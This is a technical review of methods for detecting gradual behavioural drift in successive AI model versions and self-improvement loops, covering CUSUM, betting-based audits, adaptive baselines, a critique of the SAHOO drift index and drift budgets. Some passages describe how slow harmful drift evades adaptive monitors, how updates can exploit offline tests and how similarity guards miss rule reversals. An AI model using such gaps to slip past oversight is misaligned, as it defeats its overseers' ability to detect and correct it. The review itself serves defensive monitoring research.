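log( f_1(z) / f_0(z) ) = z²/2 − (z − δ)²/2 = δ(z − δ/2).

For normally distributed scores, CUSUM with k = δ/2 adds the log-likelihood ratio for a shift of δ standard errors, divided by the constant δ, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. The same rule works for other distributions if each round adds the log-likelihood ratio itself.

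The average run length is the average number of measurements before an alarm. It shows how often false alarms occur when nothing has changed and how long it takes to detect a change of a given size. The table compares a three-sigma chart, which signals when a single measurement is more than three standard errors from the target, with a CUSUM that uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. Both detect changes in either direction.

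| Lasting shift (standard errors) | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.2 | 308 | about 190 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is much faster for moderate shifts and slightly slower for very large ones, so inspectors often run both, as Bourazas notes. Raising the CUSUM limit, h, adds little delay. For a CUSUM that detects only increases, Bourazas's formula shows that raising h from 5 to 6 increases the average time to a false alarm from about 940 rounds to about 2,570. The delay after a shift of one standard error grows only from 10.3 rounds to 12.3.

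The choice of k matters more. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, simulated a diagnostic system whose daily score suddenly fell by 0.6 standard deviations. With h = 4 and k = 0.6, CUSUM took 26.5 days on average to detect the drop. With k = 1 it took 184 days but produced far fewer false alarms. They also tested CUSUM on a model that reads mammograms, after an image filter had raised the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared from 83.7% to 87.6%. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, CUSUM detected the change after about four days, and false alarms were about 990 days apart.

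CUSUM also has the shortest worst-case average detection delay of any method with at least the same average time to a false alarm. The worst case is taken over all possible times of the change and all possible earlier measurements. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved this optimality in the limit where false alarms become very rare, and Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that it holds exactly.

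These proofs assume independent measurements and one abrupt change between two known distributions. In slow drift, the distribution keeps changing gradually. The theorems therefore show that CUSUM is a good candidate for detecting drift, but not that it is the best detector.

### Five hundred requests a round

Suppose the developer knows that the original model complies with exactly 2% of harmful requests. The standard error of a measurement with 500 requests is then

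√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) = 0.63 percentage points,

so each step of 0.3 points adds 0.48 standard errors to the distance from the original. The table follows the average path, on which every measurement equals the true rate.

| Round | Compliance rate | Distance from 2% (standard errors) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 3.2% | 1.92 | 2.81 |
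| 5 | 3.5% | 2.40 | 4.71 |
| 6 | 3.8% | 2.87 | 7.08 |
| 7 | 4.1% | 3.35 | 9.94 |

CUSUM signals at round 6 and a three-sigma chart at round 7, so most of the benefit here comes from using a fixed reference. The gap between the two methods grows when drift is slower. If compliance rises by only 0.05 percentage points a round, CUSUM signals at round 17, when the rate is 2.85%, while the three-sigma chart doesn't signal until round 38, when it is 3.9%.

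The average path exaggerates CUSUM's lead, because noise can push a single reading over the three-sigma limit early. If the noise is normally distributed with a constant spread, half the runs with the slower drift would raise an alarm by about round 15 with CUSUM and round 22 with the three-sigma chart. With the faster drift, the figures are round 5 and round 6.

But counts of rare events are not quite normally distributed. A model that stays at 2% will comply with 20 or more of the 500 requests about once in 320 rounds, compared with once in 740 for normal noise, and 20 is enough to cross the three-sigma line. The CUSUM for binomial counts avoids the normal approximation. To detect a rise of one standard error, it subtracts an allowance of about 11.5 from the number of compliant answers in each round and adds the result to a running total.

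The developer also has to measure the original rate, and an error in that measurement affects every later round. This is partly why the difference in the earlier comparison, with 500 answers from each version, exceeded three standard errors only at round 13.

If the original model also answers only 500 requests, there is roughly a one-in-six chance that its measured rate, the baseline, is at least 0.63 points too low. If the baseline is exactly 0.63 points too low, an unchanged model appears to have risen by one standard error, and CUSUM raises a false alarm after about ten rounds on average. If the baseline is 0.63 points too high, CUSUM detects the faster drift at round 8 instead of round 6 on the average path, and the slower drift at round 30 instead of round 17.

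Testing the original with 10,000 requests would cut the baseline's standard error to 0.14 points. A baseline too low by that much would still shorten the average time to a false alarm from about 940 rounds to 170. Measuring the original carefully is therefore worthwhile, especially because the developer can reuse the measurement if the test conditions stay the same.

Prathapan and colleagues point out that a hospital needs an initial period of normal operation to set its baseline. The method in Flynn and Yoo's *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) does not require knowing the distributions before and after the change in advance. It compares incoming data with random samples from a stored reference set and adds up the differences. A developer could use stored answers from the original model as the reference set, but would still need enough of them to represent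 that model well.

### What happens to differences between successive versions

CUSUM does not fix a rolling reference if its input is the change since the previous version. Both versions' results are noisy, so a step of 0.3 points averages only about 0.34 standard errors. This is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the sum loses 0.16 per round on average and keeps returning to zero. With steps of 0.05 points, it loses even more. The model can therefore drift indefinitely without evidence building up.

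Without the allowance and the reset, the differences do add up. If x_t is the measured compliance of version t, then

(x_1 − x_0) + (x_2 − x_1) + … + (x_t − x_(t−1)) = x_t − x_0.

Every measurement between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total is the distance from the original, so the developer is again comparing against the fixed reference.

The errors cancel only if the developer uses the same measurement of each version in both of its comparisons. If the developer collects fresh answers from both versions every time, the accumulated noise after 20 rounds would have a standard error of about 6 points, as large as the drift itself. Saving and reusing each version's answers avoids this problem and takes almost no extra work.

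A smaller allowance could also let CUSUM detect drift in the differences. An allowance of 0.15 points, for instance, would leave half of each 0.3-point step in the sum. But it would still cancel out drift of less than 0.15 points per step, and the developer does not know the speed of the drift in advance.

Some measures of change cannot be added up in this way. *RADE* (2026) proposes to track the share of test requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or refusing. This shows which requests a reviewer should inspect, but not the direction of the change. If 2% of outcomes change in each of 20 rounds, the last version may differ from the original on 40% of requests, or on none if later changes reverse earlier ones. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the last version directly with the original.

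### Betting that the model has changed

CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Anytime-valid sequential tests instead limit the probability of ever raising one, and the limit holds no matter when the tester looks at the results or decides to stop. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if the tester checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built such a test for comparing a new model with a baseline model. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the two models behave differently. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. If b is the baseline's score and b′ the new model's, the gambler's wealth becomes

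W_t = W_(t−1) × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The betting function φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to learn which scores distinguish the models. Its values stay between −0.5 and 0.5, so the gambler's wealth cannot fall below zero. The tolerance ε is the amount of change the auditor accepts, and dividing by e^ε in every round reduces that wealth to allow for it.

If the models differ by no more than ε, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the gambler ever turns one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20. The test raises an alarm at 20 dollars, so its false-alarm probability is at most 5%. If the models differ by more than ε, a good betting function makes the gambler's wealth grow. At an average growth of 1% per prompt, it would reach 20 dollars after about 300 prompts.

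Richter and colleagues first tried the test with no tolerance. They removed the safety training from three models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral 7B, and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of trials with up to 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that differed more from the original. When they compared a model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

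They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks and tested whether it had become more toxic. The model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences changed most, more than a version of Llama 3 trained to refuse less. With a strict tolerance, the test identified all five models as changed in every trial. In another experiment, it distinguished Llama 3's translations from those of a stronger multilingual model in nearly all trials after 100 samples.

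The strict tolerance was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The version trained to refuse less was 0.076 from Llama 3, 20 times as far. Suppose a developer audits each new version against the one before it, and every update moves the model by 0.0038 in the same direction. Each pair is within the tolerance, so each audit has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm. After 20 updates, the model can be as far from the original as the version trained to refuse less. If the developer used the original as the baseline, the same test would have a large difference to detect.

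Repeating the audit also raises the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent audits, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of raising at least one. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the developer could require the gambler to reach 400 dollars in each audit instead of 20. At 1% growth per prompt, this increases the number of prompts needed from about 300 to 600.

The developer could instead run one continuous test against the original and let the gambler keep the same wealth from version to version. But a long period without drift would then make later drift slower to detect. A gambler who starts with one dollar and loses 1% per prompt on an unchanged model has about five cents left after 300 prompts, and then needs roughly 300 winning prompts to get back to one dollar. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses this by adding change-point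 detection to the bets. It combines many bets that start at different times. Like CUSUM's reset, this lets a recent bet grow even if the older ones have lost nearly everything.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies anytime-valid detection to product updates. A company approves updates using offline tests and audits a share of them by measuring their real effect. The detector compares these effects with the predictions from the tests and can trigger a return to the earlier system, with one false-alarm budget for its whole lifetime. In a simulation where the updates began to exploit the offline tests, auditing 40% of them caught the problem in 96% of runs, at a median of 3.5 periods after it began. The simulation assumed that the company knew the normal relationship between tests and effects exactly, and the paper notes that a fully valid version would have to account for uncertainty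 in that relationship.

### Baselines that follow the system

Some systems are supposed to change. An assistant that learns new facts will move away from its original answers, and a test against a fixed baseline will flag this as drift. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this problem in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, using five simulated agents that questioned one another and stored the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions kept changing, so the agents had to keep learning to stay accurate.

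The researchers summarised the whole group's behaviour as one number per round. A control chart with a baseline from rounds 100 to 300 soon raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. When the researchers used the latest 200 rounds as the baseline instead, most of these alarms disappeared.

They then made one agent turn harmful from round 400, so that it increasingly gave other agents a meaningless phrase instead of an answer. When the change took ten rounds, the adaptive chart clearly detected it. When the agent took 800 rounds to reach the same rate, the chart's baseline moved with it and the group mostly stayed within the limits. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast change but partly recovered, while after the slow change it declined gradually and settled at a lower level.

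A simple program replaced the language model in 100 further simulations of each case. The slow change set off fewer alarms than the fast one at every threshold, and with limits of five standard deviations it was almost indistinguishable from no attack. Helm and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a harmful change up to a maximum size can escape any chart of this adaptive type if it is slow enough. One of these assumptions, that measurements are independent and stable when nothing is wrong, did not hold in their own simulation.

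CUSUM can still miss a change if its baseline also moves. After a single lasting shift, measurements at the new level gradually fill the baseline window and start to look normal. The sum then stops growing, possibly before it is large enough to trigger an alarm.

With steady drift, the outcome depends on the length of the window. Suppose the baseline is the average of the previous w versions and the model moves by d in every round. The newest version is then always

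d × (w + 1)/2

away from the baseline. With a window of five versions and steps of 0.3 points, the gap is 0.9 points, or about 1.3 standard errors once the noise in the baseline is included. That exceeds the allowance of 0.5, so CUSUM would build up evidence. With steps of 0.05 points, the gap is only about 0.2 standard errors, and the baseline absorbs the drift. A longer window detects slower drift but also flags more legitimate change.

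Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow attack. Their chart tracked a single number that mixed the two. A developer who can measure them separately has an easier task, and could use a moving baseline for knowledge of current events and a fixed one for refusals. Tendencies that should change a little, such as how cautiously a model answers medical questions, are harder to monitor because someone has to decide which changes are legitimate and when to replace the baseline.

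### Many measures and correlated results

Watching several dispositions separately can reveal drift that an average would hide, but every extra measure adds false alarms. A single CUSUM for increases, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, gives its first false alarm after about 940 rounds on average. With 20 independent measures, each with its own CUSUM, the average time to the first false alarm falls to about 47 rounds.

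Raising h from 5 to 8 would bring the average time between false alarms back to about 940 rounds, but the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard error would grow from 10 rounds to 16. That is a moderate increase for watching 20 dispositions, though a loop that ships a new version every five hours would complete the six extra rounds in 30 hours.

If the measures tend to rise and fall together, their false alarms will overlap, so there will be fewer separate ones. Combining the measures in one likelihood ratio could make use of this correlation, but it requires a good model of how they vary together. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM within single answers to find where a language model starts making things up. A version that treated 33 internal measures as independent and normally distributed took 41 tokens to react, far longer than the theoretical minimum.

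Correlation between rounds can do more damage. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM with an average of 200 rounds between false alarms. If half of each round's deviation carries over to the next, the average falls to 38. Test results for successive models could be correlated this way if a server or an AI judge introduces an error that lasts several rounds. A random change in one model may also persist in the next, because each new version usually starts from the weights of the last. An alarm about that change would not be false, since the model really has changed.

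The standard remedy for correlated results is to predict each result from the previous one and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors. This is risky for slow drift. If the prediction carries over half of the previous deviation, a lasting shift appears at only half its size. If it carries over all of it, the prediction errors are just the differences between successive versions, as with a rolling reference. Rerunning the original model alongside each new version is safer because errors from a shared server or judge largely cancel in the comparison.

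### Few tests on successive models

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that developers should monitor deployed language models with sequential alarms, including alarms for changes in refusal behaviour. An alarm could lead to recalibration, an audit or the suspension of a feature. The paper contains no experiments, and few published studies seem to have tested CUSUM on successive versions of a language model.

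One of the closest studies is *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), which applied CUSUM to versions of a model saved during training to find when it began to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The study did this analysis after training had finished, so it does not show how quickly an alarm would have sounded during training or how often alarms would have been false. For one group of 34 grammar tests, a second detection method placed the change about 15% earlier on average than CUSUM did.

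Other studies compare released models at a few points in time. Kaplan lists several, including one that traced moral values across editions of 14 models and another that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. None states how small a change it could have detected. CUSUM requires that information because it measures every deviation in units of the noise.

Results on drift within conversations show that alarm settings tuned on one model can fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes alarms tuned on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule, applied to a different measure, detected 11 of 18 with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of 12 stable conversations with Llama and 3 of 12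 with Gemma.

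## A self-improvement loop with a drift alarm: the SAHOO experiment

Sahoo and colleagues describe SAHOO, a system that puts a drift alarm inside a self-improvement loop, in a 2026 workshop paper for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The alarm compares each new answer with the first one and is meant to end the loop when the two are too far apart.

### What the loop changes

The experiment tested Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on 63 Python programming tasks, 63 school mathematics problems and 63 questions that invite common misconceptions. The system scored each answer against a known correct solution, checked it against a list of constraints and measured its distance from the first answer. The constraints required, for example, that code be valid Python and that the model invent no facts. The system then added the results to a new prompt and the model tried again, for up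 to 20 cycles.

The SAHOO loop changes only the prompts and answers. It has no training step, so the model has the same weights after 20 cycles as at the start. The paper's "constraint preserving loss" sounds like training, but it is a list of broken constraints that the system adds to the next prompt. The notation is also confusing because it suggests that every cycle produces a new model.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local improvement, which lasts for one episode, from changes that a system carries into later work. SAHOO's improvement seems to be local, since the SAHOO paper describes nothing that carries over from one task to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites SAHOO as evidence that alignment can shift over a limited sequence of updates.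 Those updates are revised answers, so the evidence is similar to that from chains of rewritten texts and is of little use for judging drift across successive versions of a model.

### Four distances in one index

The Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four distances from the starting point:

index = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical.

- The semantic distance compares the model's average activations for the two answers. If s is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, the distance is (1 − s)/2.
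- The distributional distance measures how far the activations for a group of recent answers have moved from those at the start.
- The structural distance is the average relative change in features such as length, number of lines and the presence of lists or code blocks. No feature can count for more than 1.
- The lexical distance compares how often each word or part of a word occurs.

Sahoo and colleagues chose this fixed reference so that short-term noise would not hide slow drift.

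The semantic part adds at most 0.38 to the index, so it can never reach the alarm threshold of 0.44 alone. The distributional part uses the same kind of activations and would usually rise with it. Formatting can also have a large effect. Doubling an answer's length brings the length feature to its maximum, and adding a list to an answer that had none does the same for the list feature. If every structural feature changed this much, the index would rise by 0.21 even if the content stayed the same.

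### How the threshold was set

Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and the threshold in a short trial with three cycles per task. Experts labelled whether each answer showed substantial drift. The threshold is the value with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of alarms that are correct against the share of drifted answers that trigger the alarm.

The trial had six tasks according to one part of the paper and 18 according to another, so its three cycles produced either 18 or 54 answers. Either number is small for fitting four weights and a threshold. Sahoo and colleagues do not report the F1 score they reached or how many answers the experts labelled as drifted, so the alarm's error rates are unknown. They also did not test the alarm on drift of a known size, whereas Kaplan used measured doses of harmful training. The main experiment allowed 20 cycles, but the trial's three cover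 little more than the early rise in the index.

The loop is supposed to stop as soon as one of these things happens:

- quality changes by less than 0.01 in three consecutive cycles
- the index exceeds its threshold
- the estimated risk of losing earlier quality gains exceeds its own threshold
- an answer satisfies none of the constraints
- the loop reaches the maximum number of cycles

The rule about constraints is weaker than it may seem, because an answer that breaks one constraint but satisfies the others does not stop the loop.

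### Better answers and a nearly constant index

| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Relative gain | Mean index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

The system built its feedback partly from scores against correct solutions, so the gains are not evidence that the model can improve without help. Outside feedback of this kind also helped in the earlier experiments on translation.

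Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident statements. Yet the mean index for truthfulness was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than for the other tasks, while individual values typically varied by about 0.12. The index therefore hardly separated tasks where the model made things up from tasks where it broke no rule. The comparison is imperfect because the constraints on code and mathematics were easier to satisfy. A better test would have compared the index for answers that broke a constraint with the index for answers that did not, but the paper does not include this comparison.

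The averages also don't show what happened on individual tasks. If the values were normally distributed, with a mean of 0.335 and a standard deviation of 0.12, roughly one in five would lie above 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues do not report how high the index rose on the 68 tasks where it trended upwards, or how many of those tasks crossed the threshold. A single threshold also does not detect a steady rise that stays below it, whereas CUSUM would add up the increases.

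The SAHOO paper describes the flat or downward trend on the other tasks as improving alignment. A falling index shows only that later answers resembled the first one more closely, which may be a step backwards if the first answer was wrong. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that the index measures drift from the model's initial behavior, good or bad.

### Whether the alarm stopped anything

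The paper does not state how often the drift alarm ended a loop, and the rate can't be worked out from its other numbers. The text first reports that 27.5% of tasks converged, meaning that their quality stopped changing, but it gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%, the percentage reported later. A figure caption matches the 27.5%, stating that 72.5% of tasks did not converge within 20 cycles.

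The number of cycles is just as unclear. Sahoo and colleagues count 3,780, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, which would mean that no loop stopped early. But they also report that 173 tasks stopped after 8.2 cycles on average, which would make the total about 1,740. The remaining 16 tasks supposedly ran to the last cycle, yet they also crossed an unspecified threshold after 4.5 cycles on average. If all the loops kept running, the alarm only measured drift and did not stop any of them.

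Other results have similar problems. The paper reports 170 drops in quality, 117 of them in one task, but a task with 20 cycles cannot have 117 in which quality dropped. The paper also reports 170 constraint violations, so the two counts may have been mixed up.

Sahoo and colleagues also divide the quality gain by the drift index to measure improvement per unit of drift. They report ratios of 0.67 for code, 0.67 for mathematics and 0.60 for truthfulness, but dividing the averages in the table gives about 0.38, 0.35 and 0.07. Averaging the ratios of individual tasks can give a different result, but a gap this large needs an explanation. Their conclusion that improving truthfulness leads to a greater loss of alignment partly depends on these ratios.

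Even if the figures were consistent, the experiment could not show that the alarm reduced drift, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run a loop without it. They expect that such a loop would drift much more. The index may have stayed low because the alarm worked, or because a model that keeps revising its answer to the same question soon makes only small changes. Ending every loop whose index passes 0.44 would also keep the average down, whether or not the alarm picked out harmful changes.

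Pu and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a modified improvement process preserves safety better should compare it with the original under similar conditions. For SAHOO, this could mean rerunning the same tasks while recording the index but not letting it stop the loop or influence the prompts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends testing for drift with a fixed set of safety questions, which would have given SAHOO a measure of drift independent of the index.

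### Changes in wording and changes in values

The index mostly measures how an answer looks and what it is about. A model can explain the same refusal in new words and raise the index, or reverse an instruction by changing one word and barely change it.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a drift guard from a working agent system. Like SAHOO, the guard relies on cosine similarity. It caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the similarity stayed at 0.96. At that similarity, SAHOO's semantic distance would be 0.02, which would add less than 0.01 to the index. The guard was especially poor at detecting changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". An agent that gradually loosened its own rules might make these kinds of edits.

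The test sets were small, and SAHOO uses different activations and three other distances. Some of the models Frias tested also did better. The best two ranked the reversal as more distant than the faithful paraphrase 79% to 90% of the time when both changed a similar share of the words. The activations can therefore contain useful information about meaning, but a similarity threshold may not detect it.

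Length can distort the semantic distance as well. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that averaged activations become more alike as texts get longer, whatever the texts are about. The activations for all tokens share a large common part, and averaging over more tokens cancels more of what distinguishes them. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected similarity is about

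1 / √( (1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n) ),

where ρ is the size of the varying part relative to the common part. In one of their simulations, ρ is about 41. If the first answer has 100 tokens and a later one grows from 100 to 400, the expected similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.80. SAHOO's semantic distance then falls from 0.15 to 0.10, although the content is no more similar than before. The structural distance rises with the extra length, so padding an answer pushes two parts of the index in opposite directions.

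### A bound that ties drift to quality

Sahoo and colleagues also derive a bound on expected drift. Let Q_c be the quality of the answer at cycle c and D_c its drift. They assume that

|D_c − D_(c−1)| ≤ L × |Q_c − Q_(c−1)|,

where L is a constant. Drift can then change by at most L times the change in quality. Adding up all C cycles gives

D_C ≤ D_0 + L × Σ |Q_c − Q_(c−1)|.

The SAHOO paper concludes that expected drift grows at most in proportion to C when quality improves steadily, and only with √C when quality fluctuates around the same level.

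The second conclusion is wrong. The net change in quality does grow with √C, because rises and falls partly cancel, but the bound adds up their absolute sizes. Suppose the changes are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 20 cycles, the typical net change is 0.22, while the absolute changes add up to about 0.80. After 100 cycles, the figures are 0.5 and about 4. If L is 1, the bound is then about 4, which is too loose to be useful for an index with an alarm threshold of 0.44.

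The assumption itself is a more serious problem. It means that drift cannot change unless quality does, which excludes the changes that a quality check would miss. For example, a model can rewrite a correct program with a different layout and variable names. The program still passes every test, so its quality is unchanged, but the index rises. An answer can also become more overconfident while remaining correct.

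The paper supports the assumption with a separate argument that small changes to an answer cause small changes in the index. That argument does not connect the index to quality, because a one-character change can break a program and a complete rewrite can work as well as the original.

A further result states that drift settles at a fixed level if L is below 1. It relies on another assumption, that expected drift follows

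D_(c+1) = L × D_c + L × μ,

where μ is the average quality gain per cycle. With L = 0.9 and μ = 0.01, drift would settle at 0.09. But if quality stopped improving, this equation would make drift shrink by a tenth in every cycle, as if the answer were returning to its original form. Under the assumption behind the first bound, drift would stay exactly where it was.

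## Budgets for total change from a fixed reference

Under a drift budget, no update may leave a tendency more than a set distance from where it was in the original model. This limits total drift directly, without SAHOO's assumption that drift and quality move together.

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and the developer tolerates a fall of 2 percentage points. With a rolling reference, each update can lower the rate by 2 points, so 20 updates can lower it by 40 points, to 58%. With the original model as a fixed reference, the rate must stay at or above 96% however many updates there are.

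The fixed reference also worked with noisy tests in Feng and colleagues' simulation of steady decline. The original program had a sensitivity and specificity of about 79%. The rolling reference let through about nine updates, and both measures fell to about 72%, outside the 5-point margin. The fixed reference let through about one, and both ended near 78%.

Drug regulators face the same choice. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered drug trials, describes guidelines that typically aim to preserve at least half of the older drug's effect. If three successive drugs each kept half of the previous one's effect, the third would have an eighth of the original drug's effect. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing non-inferiority margins at least partly on the older drug's trials against placebo.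 Comparison with placebo gives regulators a reference that does not weaken from one drug to the next.

### A separate budget for mistakes

The limit of 2 points is not enough on its own because tests are inexact. Any test may wrongly pass an update that exceeds the limit, and the risk of at least one such mistake grows with every test.

An error budget limits this risk over the whole series of tests. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) build one into a self-modifying system in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own program only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test of whether the new version scores higher than the current one.

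If test k wrongly accepts an update with probability at most α_k, the chance of any wrong acceptance is at most the sum of all the α_k. With a total budget of 5%, the developer can set

α_k = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

This gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The sum never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the terms cancel. Every test uses its share, including tests that end in rejection.

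The later tests are so strict that they reject many good updates. In one of the paper's calculations, a test with up to 512 observations detected a small improvement 29% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for the tenth test. No test with the same number of observations could have exceeded 15% at that stricter level. Wu and colleagues also prove that, if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many updates, even if it runs forever.

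Their experiments give little reason to prefer a shared error budget over a separate 5% limit for each test. In simulated runs of 40 rounds, the shared budget cut the share of runs with a wrongly accepted update from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the updates it kept out would have changed nothing, and the systems performed worse because they missed useful updates. A shared budget becomes more valuable in longer runs, where the risks of separate tests add up.

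Feng and colleagues kept their error budget from running out by counting only mistakes in a moving window of recent tests. Part of the budget returns as old tests leave the window. This allows more updates but no longer limits errors over the software's lifetime. They suggest that human experts could carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years and let an automatic policy approve updates in between.

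An error budget does not limit total change. If a gate tolerates a 2-point loss from the previous version, the score can fall 40 points over 20 updates even when every approval is correct. Requiring a higher score at each update prevents losses only in what that score measures.

A higher average score can also hide losses on individual tasks. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. They prove that the guaranteed gains from a series of updates add up with high probability, even though each adopted agent becomes the next reference. Their gate accepts a new agent that does slightly worse on tasks the previous agent could already do, if it gains enough elsewhere. They also derive a limit on the average change per task since the original agent, but this limit grows with each update.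 Because scores run from 0 to 1, the limit no longer rules anything out once it reaches 1.

### Protecting some abilities while improving others

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines an error budget with a drift budget. The developer chooses which objectives the agent should improve and which capabilities it must protect. An update must improve at least one objective by a set amount over the current version, and it may not fall more than a set tolerance below a fixed reference on any protected capability. For a coding agent, this could mean that the share of problems solved must rise by at least 1 percentage point over the current version, while the share of malicious requests refused may be at most 2 percentage points below the original version's.

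The agent cannot change the update once testing begins, and the test sample must be new. If the agent sees the results and revises the update, the revision needs another new sample. An update that breaks certain requirements, such as limits on the agent's access to data, fails regardless of its score. An update that passes runs on a small share of the work before it becomes permanent.

The usual evaluator may favour the new version, for example because it likes the new style of writing. The developer therefore scores both versions on a separate calibration sample, using the usual evaluator and a more trusted procedure such as a panel of human raters. For each capability, Lonkar calculates a cautious estimate of the true change:

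L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c) / m).

Here d is the average change that the usual evaluator measures on n test items, and w is the average amount by which it overstates the change on m calibration items. The square-root terms allow for chance in the two samples, with accepted error probabilities e and c. A protected capability passes only if L is at least −ε, where ε is the tolerance. A small sample therefore tends to block an update, as it does under the rule for medical software.

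The error probabilities come from one shared budget α. With R capabilities and objectives to test, the j-th update gets

e = c = 3α / (π² j² R)

for each of them. The sum of 1/j² over all j is π²/6, so all the error probabilities together add up to α.

### Replacing the reference

A fixed reference can become outdated. The original agent may depend on tools that no longer exist, or the developer may want to protect improvements made since then. Lonkar allows a replacement only after a bridge test, which compares the new reference with the old one on every protected capability. The test needs new samples and its own share of the error budget.

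Let Q(A) be the score of version A on a protected capability. The original reference is A_0, later references are A_1, A_2 and so on, and A_K is the current one. The total change since the original is

Q(A) − Q(A_0) = [Q(A) − Q(A_K)] + [Q(A_K) − Q(A_(K−1))] + … + [Q(A_1) − Q(A_0)].

The first bracket is at least −ε, because version A passed its test against the current reference. Each of the others is at least −ρ_k, where ρ_k is the tolerance of that bridge test. Therefore

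Q(A) − Q(A_0) ≥ −(ε + ρ_0 + ρ_1 + … + ρ_(K−1)).

With a tolerance of 2 points for updates and three bridge tests with tolerances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 points, the capability can fall by at most 4 points, no matter how many updates there are between the bridge tests.

But the formula does not limit how often the developer replaces the reference. Suppose every update becomes the next reference and both tolerances are 2 points. Twenty updates then involve 19 bridge tests, and the permitted fall is 2 + 19 × 2 = 40 points, as with a rolling reference. A drift budget therefore has to limit the sum of the bridge tolerances too, for example by halving the tolerance each time, from 1 point to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on. The bridges can then never add more than 2 points, although each halving requires about four times as many test items.

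If the original still runs, the developer can compare the new version with it directly instead of adding up the tolerances. Adding them works only if every comparison uses the same measure and the same kinds of tasks. A developer who rewrites the refusal test, for example, cannot add old results to new ones and would have to rerun the stored versions on the new test.

### A simulation of a biased evaluator

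Lonkar tested the approval rule only on artificial numbers, not on a real agent. Each simulated campaign had ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. A good update raised the main score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. The rule was supposed to accept only improvements of at least 0.05, with an error budget of 5% for the whole campaign.

When the evaluator overstated every change by 0.25, a harmful update looked like an improvement of 0.15. A gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns would have had no harmful updates by chance, so the gate must have accepted nearly all the harmful updates. The calibrated gate accepted no harmful updates in 3,000 campaigns.

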